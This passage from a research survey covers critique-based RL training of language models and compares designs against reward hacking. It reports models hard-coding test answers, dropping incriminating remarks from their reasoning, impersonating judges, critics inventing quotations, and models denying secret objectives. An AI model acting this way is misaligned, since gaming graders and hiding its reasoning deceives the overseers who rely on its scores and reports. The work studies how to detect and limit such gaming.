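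A critique in the policy's prompt doesn't create this incentive by itself. In RLTF self-distillation, for example, the incentive depends on whether the scorer of the second attempt reads the reasoning. If the scorer sees only the output, removing an incriminating remark from the reasoning while keeping the shortcut doesn't raise the score. If the scorer also reads the reasoning, the policy has the same incentive as under a penalty, and the critique may help it learn to omit such remarks sooner. "Your notes say that matching the three tests is enough" reveals both that someone reads the notes and which remark caused the objection. A policy trained on scores alone would have to learn this over many attempts, while a reward-seeking policy that sees the critique could act on it immediately.

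Showing the critique only to a teacher still risks training the student not to mention cheating in its reasoning, even when the judge comments only on the code. In SDPO, the tokens that the teacher corrects may include the student's reasoning. After reading "You stored the expected answers", the teacher would probably give a lower probability both to the stored answers in the code and to the reasoning that states the plan to store them. Training would then discourage both. Leaving the reasoning out of the loss would remove this direct effect.

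Many comments on reasoning have nothing to do with cheating, and these seem much safer. If a critique points out that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, not 31, correcting the reasoning also improves the answer. Yan and Hewitt cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning became less revealing when the reward for it conflicted with the reward for the output. A critique creates that conflict when it objects to the mention of a shortcut that raises the score, but not when it corrects a sum.

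But if good reasoning is rewarded, a policy can learn to write reasoning that only looks sound. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that hacking persists even when a judge checks each step. One method listed in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) rewards the reasoning behind a program only if the program runs correctly. This prevents rewards for plausible reasoning behind broken code, but it wouldn't help with the sorting function, which passes all three tests.

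### The case for commenting on conduct

A low score doesn't identify the policy's mistake, and a shortcut often doesn't get a low score. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found models answering science questions correctly by guessing an answer and checking it rather than deriving it. A reward based only on the final answer is the same for both methods. The paper conjectures that such rewards teach models to guess and check, and recommends penalising the process as well as the outcome.

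Some agents may also not realise that a shortcut is forbidden. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that two judges both labelled as reward hacking. In 291 runs (43%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. A specific comment might help most in these cases, because the agent seems to have misunderstood what the task was for. In another 113 runs (17%), the agent questioned whether its method was valid and submitted the result anyway. Telling these agents about the rule would add little to what they had already written.

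Newer models also cheat on ordinary tasks. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on such tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Yan and Hewitt provide some evidence on what words can do that scores can't. Their remedy for uninformative reasoning puts a description of the reward into the training prompts:

1. During an ordinary training run, the program saves outputs and their rewards every ten steps.
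2. Another model reads the outputs for the five prompts with the most varied rewards, and writes eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour.
3. The program keeps the description that most raises an untrained model's reward when it is in the prompt.
4. Training starts again, with the description in half of the prompts. As in RLTF self-distillation, the model learns to produce the resulting reasoning and answers from the original prompt alone.

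One description read, in part, "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality". The table shows averages over the three models. The detection score is the share of outputs flagged in the models with the wrong reward, multiplied by the share left unflagged in the controls, so a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Task | Hacking, ordinary training | Hacking, with description | Detection, ordinary training | Detection, with description |
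|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Comparing answers | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. False alarms also rose, most of all on the comparison task, where the monitor also flagged models that had trained on the correct reward. Hacking fell only slightly on average, and most of that fall came from one model on the word-limit task.

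So text about the reward can make reasoning more open, whereas Google's penalty made it less open. This is limited support for visible critiques. The descriptions consisted almost entirely of grader information and expressed no disapproval, and the program chose each one because it helped an untrained model earn a faulty reward. Yan and Hewitt didn't test a comment such as "don't favour Gemini", which could reduce the bias or only how much the model mentions it.

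A judge can also look for cheating without reading the model's reasoning. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge examined every program that passed its tests, along with the test code, and successful hacks received zero reward. The developers used the judge's findings only to penalize hacks, but a critique could also tell the policy what the judge found, such as "the function returns stored answers for three inputs". Such a comment gives the policy a reason to change its code but not its reasoning. It also reveals what the judge can detect, so the policy might look for shortcuts that are harder to spot in code.

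Accusations of cheating need to be right, because a false one could teach a policy to avoid a legitimate method. In Beam's training, other judges checked whether suspicious successes came from exploiting gaps in the tests, or whether the hidden tests required something the task never mentioned.

### Rewarding honest admission separately

A developer can also ask the policy whether it took a shortcut. If admitting it costs the policy its reward, training favours denial. The alternative is to score the admission separately, for accuracy alone, and leave the task score as it was. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point for the task, an accurate report earns another 0.5, and the grader recognises a false denial with probability q:

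| After taking a shortcut | Admission cancels the task reward | Separate reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Admit it | 0 | 1.5 |
| Deny it | 1 − q | 1 + 0.5 × (1 − q) |

In the first column, denying a shortcut earns more than admitting it unless the grader catches every lie. In the second, admitting it earns more if the grader catches any lies. But an admitted shortcut earns 1.5, the same as an honest solution with an accurate report. The separate reward therefore gives the developer better information but gives the policy no reason to avoid shortcuts.

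*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards a model for admitting in its reasoning what influenced its answer. The researchers add something to a prompt that may influence the answer. One check uses only the answer to determine whether the model followed that influence. Another uses only the reasoning to determine whether the model openly gave the influence as a reason. The model gets a positive reward for doing both, a penalty for doing only one, and zero for doing neither.

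This is feedback on reasoning, which Google avoids, but it encourages disclosure by penalising silence. However, if the model earns a positive reward for following a hint and admitting it, it does better by following the hint than by ignoring it, unless the task reward makes up the difference.

Training a model to admit factual errors can also make it more willing to admit hidden objectives. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, correctly or not, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking only one airline's flights despite the cost, and told them to keep it confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having such an objective, while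 the fine-tuned model admitted it so reliably that detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

The fine-tuned model still pursued the secret objectives as successfully as before, and another model monitoring its work was no better at noticing this. Li and colleagues trained the model by imitation rather than with a reward, so the study doesn't test the incentives in the table. The objectives were also written in the model's prompt, where it could easily find them when asked. A policy may have more trouble reporting a habit it picked up from its judge, since it may have no description of that habit.

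When a policy admits to conduct that its output doesn't show, the critic could use the admission to explain what the policy should have done. If the critic also lowers the task score because of what the policy admitted, that discourages admissions and returns the incentives to those in the table's first column.

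## Which arrangements keep the teaching and limit the gaming?

A critique can be useful even if the policy never sees it. It can improve the reward model, which makes the scores harder to game, or it can point a judge to a fault the judge would have missed. A developer can also let the policy learn from critiques but leave the scoring to a model that hasn't read them. None of these designs has stopped gaming completely, and most experiments test only one part of a design.

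### Correcting the reward model

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use an expert's critiques to repair a reward model that the policy has started to exploit. The expert has time for only a small share of the outputs in a training run, so a cheaper model, the proxy, does the scoring. The method works like this:

1. The expert writes critiques of a sample of the policy's outputs and scores them.
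2. The proxy learns to assess outputs as the expert does. Either it trains on the expert's assessments, or its prompt includes some of them as examples or a rubric based on them.
3. The policy trains with GRPO on the proxy's scores.
4. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, or when a check of about 100 outputs shows that the expert's scores have fallen.
5. The expert criticises outputs from the latest policy, the proxy learns from these critiques, and training continues.

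The new critiques are valuable because they cover whatever the policy has just learned to do. Suppose the proxy overrates stories that end with a sunset, so the policy starts to end every story that way. The expert criticizes these endings, and the updated proxy stops rewarding them, but the policy never sees the critique.

Ye and Benton tested the method on two tasks, each with a stronger model as the expert. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The proxy started as a copy of the policy. The table shows each version's gain as a percentage of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores. It also shows how many fewer expert assessments the other versions needed than direct training, which took on the order of 100,000.

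| Proxy | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never corrected | 8% | 39% |
| Corrected through its prompt | 35%, with 50 times fewer | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on less feedback | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Changing the proxy's prompt helped with stories but not with plans, where the uncorrected proxy did just as well. Fine-tuning worked for both.

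Learning from the expert's written critiques seems to make the proxy harder to exploit. When the proxy learned only from the expert's scores, the policy was exploiting it within 200 steps of every update, even though the proxy had as much data as in the last row. A proxy that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that had both. However, the scores-only proxy also produced its scores directly, whereas the others wrote an assessment first, so some of their robustness may come from reasoning before scoring.

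The expert that corrected the proxy also measured the results, so the experiment shows that the policy came closer to what the expert rewards, but not that another reader would prefer the stories. If Opus overrates some kind of prose, the proxy will learn to overrate it too. Ye and Benton ran each version only once or twice. A human expert might also be less consistent than a model.

### Changing which criteria count

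A shortcut that satisfies a fixed rubric earns its reward at every step. Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves out a random part of the rubric each time:

reward = weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets / weight of all kept criteria

The method scores all answers to a prompt on the same kept criteria within a step, because GRPO would otherwise compare answers graded by different standards. It always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one pass, so the method requires no extra judging.

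To measure gaming, the researchers again compared the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) with the gold judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) on questions outside the training set, using the full rubric. They recorded the gap between the two scores and the rate of overclaiming, which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected. The table compares ordinary training of Qwen3-8B with training that dropped about half the criteria. All figures except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600.

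| Measure | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Late gold score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Gap between judges (points) | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaiming | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout mainly reduced the decline after the peak but did not prevent it. By step 600, the gold score on science had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it. With the full rubric, late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

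The effect may be limited for a mathematical reason. If dropout removes each criterion with probability f, an answer's expected lead over its group is multiplied by 1 − f, whatever the lead consists of. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes that factor. A shortcut therefore still raises an answer's reward on average, and dropout only makes that gain less reliable. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With f = 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second only 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind the method, not as an established explanation.

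Dropping too many criteria removes the substance of the rubric along with the shortcuts. At 60% dropout, the late gold score on medical questions was 27.7%, slightly worse than with no dropout. Repeated criteria are also a problem, because if a rubric states the same requirement in three ways, dropping criteria independently at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, across two subjects and three model sizes. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, so a developer could use it with dropout.

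The policies in these experiments saw only scores. If a developer also showed them critiques, each critique would have to cover only the criteria kept at that step, to keep the policy from reading about the others. Even then, the policy would eventually see the whole rubric.

### When extra points hide a missed decision

A rubric can also reward the wrong answers because of how it adds up points. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. An answer that meets nine of them but doesn't tell the parent to seek urgent care scores 0.9.

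*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics of this kind. The model's score on detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

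Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. Mahmoud and colleagues had found the same reversal. On writing tasks, though, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. On science tasks they disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro choosing the untrained model 1% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 90% of the time.

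The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medicine, these are ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding what to do next. A group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care:

reward = weight of the groups that count / total weight

If the ten criteria were split into two equal groups, an answer that missed the advice about urgent care would get no credit for the group containing that criterion, and would score 0.5 instead of 0.9.

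The table separates this change from other possible explanations. All figures are averages over three runs, apart from those for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Detailed rubrics | Doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
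| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. The same criteria did less harm when the researchers changed only how the criteria were counted, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed gaps in the rubrics. In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately rather than from strict grouping.

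ProRubric recovers less than 40% of the loss, and its policy still does much worse than the untrained model on the doctors' criteria. The group scores are still added together, so extra material can raise the total. The policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

The study also includes a test that developers can run before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how each reward changed. Adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points and ProRubric's by 2.2. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points and lowered ProRubric's by 5.8. Deleting the most important advice lowered the ordinary reward by only 0.9 points and ProRubric's by 2.2. A developer who finds such flaws can fix the rubric before any policy exploits them or any critique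 recommends the exploit.

### Letting a critic address the judge

In debate training, the critic writes for the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on hard mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) A generator solves a problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge is not trained, and it votes eight times. If six votes favour the generator, the generator earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

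In the main version, the generator never sees the critique. In a longer version, it sees the critique but uses it only to write a rebuttal for the judge, not to revise its solution. However, the generator and the critic are the same model with different prompts, and training updates that model in both roles. Even when the generator's prompt contains no critique, the model has still been trained on what persuades the judge to reject a solution.

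The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On new problems, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone. Training with an exact check reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the exact check. Accuracy then declined with the judge alone but held up much better with debate. This difference matters for tasks without known answers, because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

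Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues did not see this impersonation with debate, though the generator still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

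The generator also trained more slowly in debate, which weakens the comparison. For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower training would delay gaming even if the critic had no effect. It doesn't so easily explain the higher peak, or why debate also did better when the researchers weakened the judge.

The critic also games the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for going over, which kept the contest balanced. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though accuracy remained stable. Limits this short can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

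Instructions to be fair made no lasting difference. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to find fault anyway. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Allowing a rebuttal helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one. According to Kenton and colleagues, a concurrent study by another team found that the generator became more accurate while the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

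Their experiments also support the earlier inference that information about a grader transfers easily. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than gains in correct answers did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

Debate is therefore a promising way to make scores harder to game, but the evidence here comes only from mathematics. In open-ended work, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

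### One model to criticise, another to score

If the same judge writes the critique and scores the revision, it may reward the policy simply for following its advice. A separate scorer that hasn't read the critique has no such advice to look for. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* uses this separation to train a policy on writing and research reports:

1. The policy writes a draft, and the critic writes four critiques of it.
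2. The policy revises the draft once under each critique.
3. A judge rewards the critic if the critique names a real weakness, the policy acts on it, and that aspect of the text improves.
4. The updated critic and the policy then produce new revisions. The judge compares each one with its draft, this time without seeing the critique.
5. Direct preference optimization makes the preferred revisions more likely as first attempts.

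The policy and the critic were both versions of Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-120b was the judge. One experiment tested what the critiques contributed before the policy had any training. It kept the drafts, the reviser and the test judge the same and changed only the feedback:

| Feedback | Average score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No revision | 72.3 |
| Revision without a critique | 73.3 |
| Revision with general advice | 73.3 |
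| Revision with a critique of a different text | 72.9 |
| Revision with a critique of this text | 75.1 |

Most of the gain came from comments specific to the text being critiqued. When the critique was replaced with one the same critic had written about a different text, results were worse than with no critique. This is good evidence that the critiques conveyed information about the task, since the critic's general preferences would have appeared in both kinds of critique.

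Training on the chosen revisions raised the score of the policy's first attempts from 72.3 to 76.0, or to 76.7 when the critic and the policy took turns training over three rounds. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, three students preferred the policy trained without the extra rounds 42 times and the untrained one 3 times. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on scores alone, so we can't tell how much the critiques added to the final result.

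The separation was also incomplete, because gpt-oss-120b both rewarded the critic and chose the revisions. The critic could have learned which changes that model tends to score highly. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored the critic's work on 200 prompts, it picked the same best critique as gpt-oss-120b 89.5% of the time, so the rewards probably didn't depend on a quirk of one model. But the two models may share biases.

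No published experiment seems to compare gaming when one model does both jobs with gaming when two models split them. The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues comes closest, since a fresh copy of the judge gave ratings similar to the human ones. That suggests separate contexts can matter even when the model is the same.

### Grounding critiques in tests or sources

A critic can't win with a persuasive but false objection if a program checks whether the objection is true. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to name one likely fault, such as a wrong birth date in a biography or an input on which a program fails. A separate validator then checks the date against Wikipedia or runs the program on that input. The generator never reads the objection, but it gets a reward of 0 if the fault is real and 1 if it isn't, and the critic gets the opposite.

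With Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 65% to 89%. Checking every fact reached 87% but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for this method. The gains in programming were smaller, at most 0.9 points over training on ordinary tests, but the method used only 9% of the training problems.

A test with the smaller Qwen3-4B shows which parts of the design matter:

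| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 61% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Critic that keeps training | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

Training with random verdicts was useless. The frozen critic seems to do best on the share of correct facts alone, but the policy had learned to avoid objections partly by stating fewer facts. The policy also learned the critic's habits, and by the end about 81% of the critic's objections were wrong. A critic that kept training continued to find real errors more often than the frozen one. However, the same Wikipedia check supplied the verdicts and the final results, so an error in it would have affected both.

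For open-ended work, a developer can at least require the judge to quote evidence from the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this when they regraded answers that boasted about meeting the rubric. Their stricter judge had to quote a passage in support of each criterion about content, and the researchers checked the quotes. But they used this judge only after training, not to supply the reward, so nobody knows whether a policy would learn to write passages that are easy to quote. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses an exact check for a criterion where possible, and otherwise shows the judge only the material it needs.

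Giving the evaluator a few known answers may also limit gaming. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator answered yes-or-no questions about each solution, and the policy eventually learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. Accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Those prompts were reasoning problems, though, and a few known answers in mathematics might not stop a policy from gaming the scoring of essays.

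### Removing statements about the judge

The most direct remedy would be to delete remarks such as "I prefer answers that open with a one-sentence summary in bold" from the critique before the policy or its teacher copy reads it. No published experiment seems to have compared the same critiques with and without such remarks.

The closest example comes from building training tasks for *Avalon-M1* (2026), where feedback and error messages sometimes revealed the correct answer, the rubric or the names of hidden tests. The developers responded by reporting only whether the answer was correct, its score and some counts. This removes most information about the grader, but also nearly everything that makes a critique useful for teaching. The developers discovered many kinds of fault only from what the policy did in training, not by reading the code, so a developer who filters critiques should expect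 to miss some leaks.

The critic in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) must base its advice strictly on the official scoring information and may give only one or two high-level suggestions. This keeps the advice relevant to the score, but if the scoring is faulty, the advice may also direct the policy to the fault.

A filter would probably work better if it sorted remarks by what they claim about the answer. "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge" is a claim that can be checked by another model or against a source. "I prefer a bold summary" makes no claim about the answer, so the filter can delete it. A preference presented as a fault, such as "the opening is weak", would be harder to classify. This idea is also untested, and it can't hide what the judge reveals by not commenting on something.

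### Which design for which task

The right arrangement depends on how well someone can check the result. When an exact check decides which revisions to reinforce, a bad critique mostly wastes effort, so showing critiques to the policy is less risky. For some problems, a judge that commits to its own answer before grading can replace the exact check.

Open-ended work needs a reliable independent judge, and a judge's reliability is easy to overestimate. Wahi tuned a judge until it matched the reference ratings for 80% of 15 code repositories, but it matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54. A developer should therefore measure agreement on a fixed set of cases not used for tuning, and use mechanical checks for anything a program can verify.

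Without such a judge, nobody can confirm that a rising score means better work. The policy then has more to gain from information about the grader, and the developer is less likely to notice gaming. The designs for this case mostly keep critiques away from the policy and make the score harder to exploit.

| Case | Design | What the policy learns from | What it could still game | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
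| Answers that can be checked exactly | The policy revises after a critique, and an exact check scores the revision | Critiques and exact scores | Gaps in the check; the critic's habits may also carry over | Song and colleagues and others found gains on new problems, but didn't measure gaming |
| Answers that can be checked exactly | A critic names a fault, and a program or source confirms it | Scores only | Anything the check doesn't cover, for example by making fewer claims | *RLAC* tested biographies and programs |
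| Open-ended, with a reliable independent judge | One model criticises, and a judge that hasn't read the critique chooses the revisions | Revisions that the judge prefers | Tastes that the critic and the judge share | Students preferred the results, but nobody has compared gaming with and without the separation |
| Open-ended, with a reliable but expensive judge | The judge's critiques correct a cheaper reward model | Scores only | Weaknesses of the judge itself | Ye and Benton tested two tasks, with a model as the expert |
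| Open-ended, without a reliable judge | Drop random criteria, or stop paying for each one separately | Scores only | Whatever the judge and the rubric both miss | Yang and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found less decline, but it didn't stop |
| Open-ended, without a reliable judge | A critic addresses the judge in short critiques | Scores only, though the same weights also learn to criticise | The judge, by either side | Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics |
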